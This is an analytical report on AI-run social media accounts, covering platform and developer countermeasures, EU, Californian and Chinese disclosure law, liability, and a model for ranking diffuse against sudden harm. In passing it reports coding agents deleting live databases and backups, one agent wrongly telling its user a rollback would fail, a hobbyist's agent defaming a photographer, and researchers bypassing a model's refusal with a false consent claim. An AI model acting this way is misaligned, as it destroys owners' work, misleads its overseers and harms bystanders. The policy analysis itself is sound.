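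The main advantage of giving suspected accounts' votes less weight is that a person wrongly suspected loses part of a vote rather than their account, so the platform can act on weaker evidence. But people can't easily see or appeal a lower weight, and members of a close community may lose influence because they often agree. Schroeder and colleagues also warn that ranking systems may overcompensate by favouring celebrities and established brands over ordinary users.

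The low price of manipulation suggests that platforms have room to improve. Novaknown puts the price of a Reddit upvote at $0.02 and estimates that 20 of them, costing about 40 cents, would lift a planted post into the vote range of posts that chatbots quote. That estimate combines a seller's advertised price with a separate study of which posts chatbots quote, so it isn't a tested result. A platform could have outside testers buy votes for harmless posts every month and record what it costs to reach a given position. If a ranking change works, that cost should rise.

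Platforms may not want to look closely for fake accounts, because these accounts inflate the activity figures that attract advertisers. Advertising brought in $847 million of Reddit's $895 million revenue in one quarter, according to Novaknown. Because of this incentive, Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to publish audited figures for bot traffic.

### What model developers can do

A developer that runs its own model can refuse requests, close an operator's account and pass evidence to the platforms. It can sometimes act before a campaign finds an audience, as with the French agency's news sites, or even before the first post appears, which no platform can do. These measures also burden satirists, campaigners and researchers whose legitimate requests look suspicious, and everyone who doesn't want their prompts monitored.

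Refusals and bans are easy to get around. The Zurich team falsely told the model in its prompt that the Reddit users had consented, and a banned operator can move to another company. An operator who runs a freely downloadable model privately avoids the developer's supervision altogether. Adler and colleagues note that some of these models have a function that watermarks their text as AI-generated, but people can delete it from the code. Even a perfect watermark would not help identify an AI-run account that only reposts what people have written.

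Schroeder and colleagues suggest that leading developers should run standard persuasiveness tests on their models. For a downloadable model, this is useful only before release, because a developer cannot recall copies that people already have. Bans by developers are still worthwhile, since many operators continue to use commercial models. But if developers report fewer campaigns, operators may have switched models, so platforms should compare those reports with the number of campaigns they detect on their own.

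### Warnings for users and a shared observatory

Schroeder and colleagues also propose optional "AI shields", which would label posts that probably come from a swarm, briefly explain why, and let users hide them or move them down the feed. The software could score posts on the user's own device to protect privacy. Shields let people choose what they see without removing posts from the platform, but a wrong label can damage a real person's reputation. If the system learns from user reports, a swarm could report its opponents and approve its own posts.

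Their larger proposal is an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, civil-society groups and international institutions that would agree on standards of evidence, give approved researchers access to data, and publish verified reports of incidents. These would help fill the gaps in companies' own takedown reports, and national regulators could base penalties on the observatory's findings.

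That power would make the observatory a target for political abuse. A government could press it to describe a protest movement as a swarm a week before an election, and a correction a month later would do little good. Schroeder and colleagues recognise that domestic politicians are often among the most prolific sources of manipulative information, and say safeguards must cover parties, campaigns and officeholders. They intend the observatory to improve evidence, not to impose reputational penalties, but a public finding that a movement is fake will still damage the movement's reputation.

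They are even more cautious about defensive AI agents, which would post labelled messages to counter verified manipulation. They call this perhaps the most perilous countermeasure because a government could use such agents to suppress dissent. They would allow it only under independent oversight with public criteria.

An observatory could reduce the danger by publishing its criteria in advance, letting the accused respond before it reports, and releasing enough evidence for a rival group to check its findings. Before it names anyone, its investigators should also take a blind test on a mix of known past influence operations and genuine grassroots campaigns from across the political spectrum. The observatory is not ready to publish if they mistake many of the genuine campaigns for swarms, or do so more often for one political side.

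## Applying disclosure and platform law

Platforms can write their own rules about bots, but the law also requires some operators to disclose that an AI runs their account. Three hypothetical accounts help show when the law applies.

- Ilse posts as a retired teacher in Leipzig and argues with voters before a German election. A consultancy outside the European Union runs the account, and nobody reads the replies before the software posts them.
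- Crumb Desk is the flour mill's labelled baking helper, which also recommends products from the mill's online shop.
- Plover is a hobbyist's agent that comments on birdwatching photos. One night, without any instruction to attack people, it calls a photographer a pathetic fraud who faked a rare sighting.

### Must the account say it is an AI?

EU law usually requires disclosure for AI-run accounts. The current text of the AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 50*, contains two relevant duties. Article 50(1) requires AI systems that interact directly with people to be designed so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Article 50(4) requires a label on AI-generated text published to inform the public about matters of public interest.

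Both duties have applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment signed in July, available on EUR-Lex, postponed several other parts of the Act. Within Article 50, it delayed only the separate duty to put machine-readable marks on AI output, set out in paragraph 2. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, so that duty now applies to them as well.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list bots on social networks among the systems that Article 50(1) covers. The guidelines are not binding, but national authorities will probably follow them. An AI counts as "obvious" under the guidelines only if an average member of the audience would have almost no doubt that it is an AI. Disclosures that are easy to overlook are not enough, and neither are vague words such as "assistant".

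That could be a problem even for Crumb Desk. Its label, "Automated baking helper, run by the mill", is in its biography, and someone who sees only a reply in a thread may never open the biography. Putting "AI" in the account's display name would be safer.

Human review can remove both duties, but only if it is thorough. Article 50(1) does not cover replies that a person has properly reviewed and sent, but merely being able to step in is not enough. A level 2 account on the five-level scale of human review can therefore fall outside the duty, while accounts at levels 4 and 5 cannot. For public-interest text, a reviewer with relevant knowledge must examine the substance and at least check the facts. A person or organisation must also take editorial responsibility, and the guidelines expect their contact details to be public. A reviewer who spends 3.6 seconds on each draft would fail the first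 condition, and a covert operator could hardly meet the second without exposing itself.

California's bot law is much narrower. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, using an undisclosed bot is illegal only if the operator intends all of the following:

1. to mislead a person in California about the account's artificial identity;
2. to deceive that person knowingly about the content of the message;
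3. to encourage a purchase or sale, or influence a vote in an election, by doing so.

A bot that poses as a human but says only true things about a candidate may therefore be legal under this law. So may one that harasses a journalist or spreads a rumour about a vaccine. A clear and conspicuous disclosure protects the operator completely. A bill to amend the law stalled in committee in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025). The governor signed a separate California law on customer service chatbots on 28 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *Assembly Bill No. 1609* (2026). A shop with Californian customers should check both laws.

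China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, apply to AI-generated content regardless of the operator's intention. Services that generate text, images or other content must add a visible label where readers could be confused and a hidden label in the file's metadata. People who post the content must declare that it is AI-generated. Platforms must check for the hidden label and mark a post as suspected AI content if they find other signs of AI generation. Text copied into a post usually has no metadata, so for accounts like Ilse the platform would have to rely on the operator's honesty or on a detector.

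### Who owes the duty?

The AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market or into service under their own name, from deployers, who use one under their own authority. Article 50(1) binds only providers, as the legal commentary in Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* emphasises, while Article 50(4) binds deployers.

One organisation can be both provider and deployer. If the mill rents a finished bot from a software company, that company is the provider. If the mill builds Crumb Desk itself from an agent program and a commercial model, the mill is probably the provider. A free licence exempts components from Article 50, but not AI systems. It is debatable whether an agent program supplied without a model is a component or a system.

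This division leaves a gap when an operator rents a bot that properly discloses that it is a bot, then rewrites its persona to claim to be human. The provider has met its obligation, and the operator may be only a deployer. The European Commission gives retraining as an example of a change that makes someone the provider of a new system, but does not settle whether rewriting a persona file counts as such a change. If it doesn't, the operator has to label only public-interest text, and other deceptions would fall under fraud or consumer law.

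Being abroad does not exempt Ilse's operator. The Act covers foreign deployers who foresee that people in the EU will read the output, and the operator of a German-speaking persona aimed at German voters almost certainly does. But the consultancy's client may have no obligations under Article 50 if it paid for "online support" and asked no questions. Under the guidelines, a company that commissions an advertisement without controlling whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer, and the same reasoning could apply to the client.

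Plover's owner could rely on a different exemption, under which individuals have no deployer duties when their use is purely personal and non-professional. A regular income from the account would end it. The exemption does not cover providers, and a hobbyist who assembled the agent might count as one, because putting a system into service can include using it oneself. The guidelines' examples of such use are all companies or other organisations, so a hobbyist's position is uncertain. If the hobbyist downloaded a finished agent, its supplier should have designed it to disclose that it is an AI wherever it was reasonably likely to interact with people.

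### What must the platform do?

Under the AI Act, a platform that only carries other people's posts is not a deployer. The Commission strongly encourages such platforms to preserve labels, but the Act does not make them responsible for missing ones.

Platforms have firmer duties under the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022). A platform can lose its protection from liability if it learns of specific illegal content and does not act quickly. General awareness that bots use the site isn't enough, so a useful complaint identifies the post and explains why it is illegal. The DSA defines illegal content broadly, and a complainant could plausibly argue that an unlabelled political post qualifies because it breaches Article 50(4) of the AI Act, but this argument is untested.

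*The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* explains that the largest platforms, those with over 45 million EU users, must also regularly assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections and public debate. Article 34 of the Act, as reproduced by the compliance company Prighter, requires them to consider "inauthentic use or automated exploitation of the service". According to PPC Land, their countermeasures must be reasonable, proportionate and effective, and take account of fundamental rights.

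These duties concern the platform's systems, so a platform would not breach them by failing to detect Ilse, but it might if it had no serious method of finding accounts like Ilse. The duties do not apply to a Mastodon server with six hundred members.

California's bot law places no duty on platforms. According to the tracker ungovr, amendments to a separate AI transparency law will impose some duties on them from 1 January 2027, but these duties mainly concern the origin of images, audio and video.

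### Who can enforce the rules?

National market surveillance authorities, which also police product safety, are the main enforcers of Article 50. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the EU's AI Office takes over when one company supplies both the model and the system, or when the system is built into a very large platform. Anyone can complain to a national authority.

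Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so one with a turnover of €2 million would face at most €60,000. Authorities can also order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system, generally within 15 working days, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026).

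The European Commission enforces the DSA's systemic-risk duties, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Three cases come close to the problem of AI-run accounts:

- In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. One reason was that X's blue checkmarks were misleading, according to ACM's *First fine for non-compliance with the DSA*, from the Dutch regulator. A badge that people mistake for proof of identity would make a persona like Ilse more convincing. The Commission approved X's plan to correct the violations in July 2026, as MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports.
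- On 3 December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) accused Meta of failing to protect users from scam advertisements. One of the alleged failures was a lack of measures to detect fake accounts that post such advertisements in bulk, often automatically. Meta can still contest the findings.
- The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok after Romania's cancelled 2024 election. They were still open in 2026, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026), and two Romanian members of the European Parliament called the slow reaction "a danger to democracy".

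All three concern platforms, and there appears to be no public case yet of an authority penalising someone for running an undisclosed AI account. Article 50 is only four months old, but California's law has applied since 2019. Section 17941 names no enforcer and sets no penalty, so a prosecutor would probably have to rely on the state's general law against unfair competition. Proving what an anonymous operator intended would also be hard.

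### How the laws apply to the three accounts

| | Ilse | Crumb Desk | Plover |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Breaches the duty to disclose the AI and the duty to label political posts | Complies if people see the label when they first meet it | Should disclose itself, but it is unclear whether the hobbyist is responsible |
| EU DSA | A very large platform must address the risk from such accounts | Little effect unless a post is illegal | The platform must act on a valid complaint if the comment is illegal |
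| California | Applies only if it deceives Californians about content to affect a vote or sale | Disclosure protects the mill | Does not apply, since no sale or vote is involved |
| China | Posts need labels | Posts need labels | Posts need labels |
| Main gap | Identifying and reaching the operator | A label does not make the advice true | National law decides who pays for the harm |

A labelled account can still break other laws. If Crumb Desk told people with coeliac disease that wheat flour is safe, that would be dangerous and could breach consumer law. Ordinary advertising text needs no separate label under Article 50(4), but the guidelines exclude health claims from that exception. If Crumb Desk posts about flour and health without human review, the mill should label those posts as well as the account.

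### Do these duties bind only people who already obey?

Article 50 requires a label, but that requirement will not make Ilse's operator add one. More than 180 organisations have signed the EU's voluntary code on labelling AI content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, but an influence operation has no reason to join them. Partial compliance may even help covert accounts, since labels on some posts can make nearby unlabelled posts look more authentic.

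The objection is largely right about foreign states but weaker against companies that sell manipulation as a service, because they have offices, bank accounts and customers. The French agency that published thousands of slanted articles through invented news sites was based inside the EU. Anyone who did the same today, without labels or proper review, would breach Article 50(4). An authority would not have to prove that any article was false or changed a vote, but it would need evidence that AI wrote the articles, which a model developer's records could supply.

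Disclosure law also binds the suppliers of ready-made agents. If their products include a disclosure by default, careless operators will comply without trying. A dishonest operator will have to remove the disclosure deliberately, which is useful evidence of intent.

### Does anonymous speech deserve protection?

People can have good reasons to hide who they are. A dissident might use a model to disguise their writing style, and an employee might use one to criticise their employer. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down a state ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. A broad duty to identify the operators of political bots would face a similar challenge in the United States, which is a good argument for California's narrow focus on deception.

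An "AI-generated" label does not reveal anyone's name, and Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are dealing with an AI. Under the Commission's guidelines, agents should also disclose the person on whose behalf they act. That makes sense for an agent that negotiates a contract, but it could expose a dissident whose agent posts about a government. Regulators should require disclosure of the AI widely, but disclosure of the operator only where there is a specific reason, such as a sale or paid political advertising. A platform or court could still learn the operator's identity confidentially.

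Under the present rules, a dissident who personally reads and sends each message is outside Article 50(1), and one who acts in a purely personal capacity has no deployer duties. Enforcement may endanger anonymous speakers more than the rules themselves do, because a platform that fears a fine of 6% of its turnover may remove human accounts that merely look automated. Those users can invoke the DSA's requirement to respect fundamental rights, but it does not give them a quick remedy.

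### Who is liable for a message nobody wrote or read?

Disclosure duties apply regardless of who composed a message. Under the guidelines, a deployer is whoever decides to use the system and chooses what to use it for, even if they have no technical control over it. Ilse's operator therefore cannot avoid Article 50(4) by saying that nobody read the posts.

Liability for the content is less clear. Article 50 has no rule on compensating an insulted photographer, and the DSA leaves the grounds for a platform's liability to other EU or national law. The result can depend on the exact words. In the United States, "pathetic" is an opinion and generally not grounds for a lawsuit, but "faked a rare sighting" is a factual claim that could be defamatory. A private person suing there usually has to show that the defendant was at least negligent, while a public official must prove that the defendant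 knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. An operator who never saw the comment did not know it was false. In Germany an insult can be a crime, but only if it is intentional, and intent is hard to prove if the operator was asleep when the bot posted the comment.

Negligence is a sensible middle course between excusing operators who don't read what their agents post and making them liable for all of it. Excusing them would encourage operators not to look, while full liability would be unfair because a stranger can plant instructions in a reply that make someone else's agent misbehave. A court could ask what goal the operator set, whether abuse was foreseeable, what limits and monitoring were in place, and how quickly the operator responded. Plover's owner would have a fair defence if the agent had never attacked anyone before, could post only a few comments a day, and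 listed a working contact address. The defence would be much weaker if the owner had told Plover to be merciless about fakes.

Once the photographer complains, the operator knows about the comment, and leaving it up becomes a human decision. A victim should therefore save the post, notify the operator and the platform, and keep proof of the date.

A service that both supplies the agents and hosts their posts may be more exposed to liability than an ordinary platform. The DSA's liability protection does not cover content from the host itself or from users acting under its authority or control. iLands, whose agents must earn credits to keep running, could argue that its users set up the agents. A claimant could reply that the company designed the credit requirement that made the agents contact strangers, but a court might not consider that control.

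## Weighing hard detection against diffuse harm

A regulator or risk team may have to decide whether AI-run accounts deserve more attention than other unsupervised agents, such as those that maintain software or trade shares. A failed software agent can destroy a database in seconds, but its owner usually notices quickly. AI-run accounts typically do much less damage in a day but may keep operating for more than a year.

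### A model of total harm

A simple model puts both on one scale:

total harm = harm per day × days until corrected + harm that cannot be undone

The first part covers harm that builds up for as long as the agent keeps operating, and the last part covers one-off damage that remains after people have repaired what they can. Each loss should go in only one of the two.

Suppose a software agent does 200 units of damage in a day by deleting files, and backups undo 150 of them, leaving 50. A network of undetected accounts that does 1 unit of harm a day for 400 days does more harm, 400 units in total. But if most of the accounts' posts reach nobody and they do only 0.1 units a day, their total is 40, and the file deletion is worse.

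| Case | Harm per day | Days | Harm that cannot be undone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software agent | 0 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Accounts, higher rate | 1 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Accounts, lower rate | 0.1 | 400 | 0 | 40 |

The crossover is 50 / 400 = 0.125 units a day, so the ranking depends on the daily rate. The evidence on reach and persuasion is too poor to show whether a real network's rate is above or below a figure like this.

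Harm could be measured in hours of people's time or in money, but neither is a natural unit for lost trust in an election. Any conversion involves a value judgement, which the reviewer should write down.

The model compares one failure with one network, so to rank whole settings, we also need to know how often each occurs. Twenty such software failures a year would cause 1,000 units of harm, more than two networks at the higher rate.

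Trading has features of both settings. Kasirzadeh (2024) notes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that a small error can set off a chain of automated responses across a market. A trading firm may see its loss within minutes, but completed trades can be hard to reverse, so most of the harm would be in the last part of the formula. Some of the firm's loss is another trader's gain, so a regulator should count less harm than the firm does.

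### How much backups restore

The figure for the software agent is also uncertain. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform, in nine seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, but SC Media reports that the hosting company restored the data within an hour. In an earlier case, Replit's agent wiped a database and told the user that a rollback would not work. The user recovered the data manually, according to Fortune (2025).

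Other owners fared worse. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes an agent that destroyed a live database after mistaking it for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent deleted months of work, which left the show unable to air.

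A failure that does 200 units of damage could therefore leave between 0 and 200 units in place, so the crossover could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5 units a day. An outage also does harm that backups cannot reverse. If that harm is 30 units, the software failure's total rises from 50 to 80 units, and the crossover rises from 0.125 to 0.2 units a day.

### The argument for a high ranking

The argument for putting social platforms near the top goes like this:

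1. The harm continues until someone finds the accounts.
2. People find these accounts late.
3. The daily harm is not negligible.
4. The total harm is therefore large.

Harm from covert accounts can continue even after someone finds them. Meta publicly identified 90 accounts on X that belonged to covert networks, and five were still active on 25 April 2024, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms*. Its researchers found another 21 accounts that seemed to be linked to a Chinese network, ten of them still active. But an operator may run out of money or interest long before anyone finds the accounts. The count of days should end when the harm stops, whether or not anyone has removed the accounts.

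People often find these accounts late, although the best figures predate language models. *Twitterbots*, a study of Russian propaganda accounts, found that they stayed active for 429 days on average. According to Mimikama, a series of covert pro-Western campaigns spanned nearly five years. But Reddit hid most of the Zurich team's accounts within two weeks. Any average leaves out accounts that nobody has found, and those may have lasted longer.

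Delays in discovering influence campaigns could get worse in the United States. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported that the government was doing less to expose these campaigns just as AI was making them faster. *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026) also criticises the dismantling of the State Department's Global Engagement Center and other defences. DiResta helped run a research partnership that officials have accused of censorship, so the criticism partly defends DiResta's own work. Still, fewer investigators will probably mean later discoveries.

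The weakest premise is that the daily harm is more than negligible. The number of accounts is a poor measure of that harm. X reported finding about 200,000 Chinese bot accounts in August 2026, but only 200 of them were posting the anti-AI content that made the news, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. In the pro-Western campaigns, fewer than one in five accounts had more than 1,000 followers, and SC Media reports that they did not seem to generate meaningful engagement. If the harm were 0.02 units a day, five years of activity would add up to only about 36 units. But an account with little reach can still put a few dissidents in serious danger by deceiving them in private.

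Long survival and high daily harm may also be hard to combine. In 2019 Nimmo, who later proposed the Breakout Scale, described a campaign that created a new account for almost every post. This made the accounts harder to connect, but few people saw the posts, according to The Moscow Times (2019). A reviewer therefore shouldn't combine one campaign's duration with another's daily harm. Suppose a busy network causes 1 unit of harm a day for 60 days, while a quiet one causes 0.1 units a day for 400 days. Their totals are 60 and 40, compared with 50 for the software failure.

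### Why nobody complains

Diffuse harm also delays discovery, because no single victim has enough at stake to complain. PocketOS and its customers had every reason to complain about a 30-hour outage. But if a misleading post wastes 20 seconds for each of 100,000 readers and takes five minutes to report, anyone who reports it spends fifteen times as long on the report as they lost to the post. Many readers won't know that the post misled them.

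Other small hazards have the same problem. Shrader-Frechette (1987) explains in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* that low-level hazards often go unmonitored, partly because monitoring is difficult and expensive. Fallout from American nuclear tests reached about 400,000 servicemen between 1951 and 1962. Thousands of servicemen or their survivors blamed it for injuries and deaths, but courts had awarded benefits to only ten, because claimants struggled to prove that enough separate exposures had occurred. A user who leaves a forum after a hundred hostile replies would have similar trouble proving which ones contributed to the decision.

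A platform that waits for complaints will tend to find concentrated harm first, even if diffuse harm is greater in total. Checking a random sample of accounts avoids this bias, because an account's chance of selection doesn't depend on how badly it has hurt anyone.

### The argument for a low ranking

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. No single event on a platform is catastrophic.
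2. People adapt to fake accounts and stop believing them.
3. Human propagandists would do much the same without AI.
4. Social platforms therefore belong below settings where one failure can be disastrous.

Bot accounts rarely cause a catastrophe in a single event, which is a good reason to give priority to an agent that controls a power station. But the harm they do each day can still add up to a large total over 400 days. Elections also set a deadline for correction, because removing a network the day after a vote does not change the result. A court can annul an election, as happened in Romania in 2024, but annulment does serious harm of its own.

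In the model, an election adds to the irreversible harm. If the quiet network has a 1% chance of changing the result, and a wrong result does 5,000 units of harm, this adds an expected 50 units to the network's 40, putting it well above the software failure. Nobody can estimate that 1% reliably, so the calculation does not justify ranking every political bot highly, but it does support Schroeder and colleagues' advice to put measurement and safeguards in place before major political events.

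People probably adapt to some extent, which reduces the harm over time. If the daily harm starts at 0.1 units and falls by 0.5% each day, the 400-day total is about 17 units, compared with 40 if it stays constant. But operators can adapt too, and people may protect themselves by distrusting everyone. The Soufan Center (2026) warns that audiences may stop believing any source at all, and that various adversaries see this as a goal in itself. A reviewer who credits users for ignoring fake accounts should also count the real people and accurate reports they ignore.

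A comparison of AI risks should count only the harm that AI adds, because some human propagandists would do much the same without it. If paid staff would have done 0.7 of the 1 unit of harm a day, the AI adds 0.3, or 120 units over 400 days. The AI adds more when the operator could not have afforded staff at all, as may be true of the man in Bangladesh who produced false news with a few programs. Much of the known harm still comes from campaigns that people direct. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* distinguishes these campaigns from true swarms and notes that nobody has yet proved that fully autonomous swarm networks are widespread.

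The same subtraction of harm that people would have caused anyway applies to AI agents in software work, since human engineers also delete databases. It matters less to a moderator, who has to deal with all the harm on the platform, including harm that would have happened without AI.

The argument for a low ranking therefore weakens the case for treating AI-run accounts as an emergency everywhere, but it does not show that their total harm is small.

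### Kasirzadeh on decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. In the decisive version, a superintelligent AI causes an abrupt, large-scale disaster. In the accumulative version, many smaller disruptions weaken society until an event triggers a collapse it can't recover from. Kasirzadeh imagines a cyberattack in 2040 that blacks out power grids on three continents, after years of fake media and targeted disinformation have divided people so badly that restoring order is much harder.

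This idea reveals a weakness in the ranking model, which treats every day and every setting separately. If harms interact, the 400th day of a campaign may do more damage than the first, and distrust from fake accounts may make an unrelated emergency worse. If the daily harm starts at 0.1 units and grows by 0.5% a day, the total after 400 days is about 127 units, compared with 40 if the daily harm stays constant. Kasirzadeh recommends that oversight bodies in different sectors share data and watch for critical thresholds, which would help them notice interactions that no single platform could see.

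The analogy is limited because Kasirzadeh's subject is the collapse of civilisation, and no evidence connects today's AI-run accounts with anything close to that. The paper leaves open where the thresholds are and acknowledges that accumulating risks are hard to quantify. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that the theory is too complex to be useful by arguing that complexity is a reason to monitor more carefully. That is a good argument for measuring the harm, but not for assuming that it is large. The distinction between decisive and accumulating risks also doesn't separate platforms from software, because losing a company's database is not decisive in Kasirzadeh's sense, and many such failures could also accumulate.

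### Parfit on imperceptible harm

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be seriously wrong even if nobody notices its effect on them. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (McMahan, 2021) restates his main example. A thousand torturers each press a button that gives each of the same thousand victims an imperceptible electric shock. Every victim receives a thousand shocks at once and suffers agony for eight hours. Parfit claims that each torturer acts just as wrongly as someone who gives all thousand shocks to one victim.

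Parfit first explained that each torturer adds a little to the pain of many people, which makes a large sum. He also offered a second explanation, that the torturers together cause great suffering. In a rough draft titled *What We Together Do* (1988), he withdrew the second and argued that we never need to appeal to what a group does together.

Parfit's example undermines one excuse for running a covert network, which is that no reader was noticeably worse off. An operator with a thousand accounts has even less of an excuse than one of the torturers, because the operator is in effect pressing all the buttons. The example is closer to a case where many unconnected operators each add a little spam to the same forum.

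It matters, however, that the torturers all have the same victims. McMahan imagines a thousand "Inflictors" whose victims do not overlap, so a million people each feel one barely perceptible pain. Each Inflictor causes as much total pain as each torturer, but McMahan judges the Inflictors' acts less seriously wrong because the small pains never combine into agony. Accounts that insult the same councillor every day resemble the torturers, while spam scattered across a platform resembles the Inflictors. Political persuasion partly resembles both, because each reader's opinion may barely change but all the votes count towards a single result.

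Shrader-Frechette objects that Parfit's examples assume we know which acts caused the harm, which is the hardest thing to establish in practice. She recommends assessing how much an act raises the risk of harm instead. That approach suits platforms better, because it is often unclear whether a post has harmed anyone. Parfit gives a good reason to count small harms if they are real, but no evidence that they are. His argument is also about how wrong an act is, so it could justify a rule against covert networks without showing that investigating them is the best use of an investigator's time.

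### Recording uncertainty instead of one rank

A reviewer can record a range for each part of the model and note which figure has the weakest evidence. For the invented cases above, the record might look like this:

| | Software agent | Network of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per day | 0 to 30 | 0.1 to 1 |
| Days until corrected | 1 | 60 to 400 |
| Harm that cannot be undone | 0 to 200 | 0 to 50 |
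| Total | 0 to 230 | 6 to 450 |
| Weakest evidence | Share that backups restore | Harm per day |

The totals overlap so much that the reviewer should enter "not ranked". The extremes for the accounts may also be unrealistic, since a busy network is less likely to stay hidden. Using only the busy network that lasts 60 days and the quiet one that lasts 400 narrows the range to 40 to 110, including a possible election effect. The record should also give the crossover point, so that anyone with better evidence can check whether it changes the order. If the accounts target a few people or an election is near, the reviewer should note that separately, because the total would not show it.

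An average can help with decisions, but only alongside the range. If daily rates of 1 and 0.1 seem equally likely, the accounts' average total over 400 days is 220 units, more than four times the software failure's 50. But there is a 50% chance that the accounts are the smaller problem, and the average depends on the guess that the two rates are equally likely.

A regulator can act without settling the ranking. In his 1988 draft, Parfit describes ten miners trapped together by rising water, with an equal chance of being in shaft A or shaft B. Closing the first floodgate saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B. Closing the second does the reverse, and closing a third saves nine in either case. Parfit concludes that we should close the third, even though closing one of the other two would certainly save all ten.

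A regulator who doesn't know which setting is worse can choose inexpensive measures for both. In the PocketOS case, a delay before deletions took effect could have reduced the damage, but SC Media reports that the hosting company had none. Platforms could check a random sample of accounts each month and estimate how many people saw their posts. After a few months, the regulator could use the results to narrow the estimated range of harm per day and see whether the two settings can be ranked.
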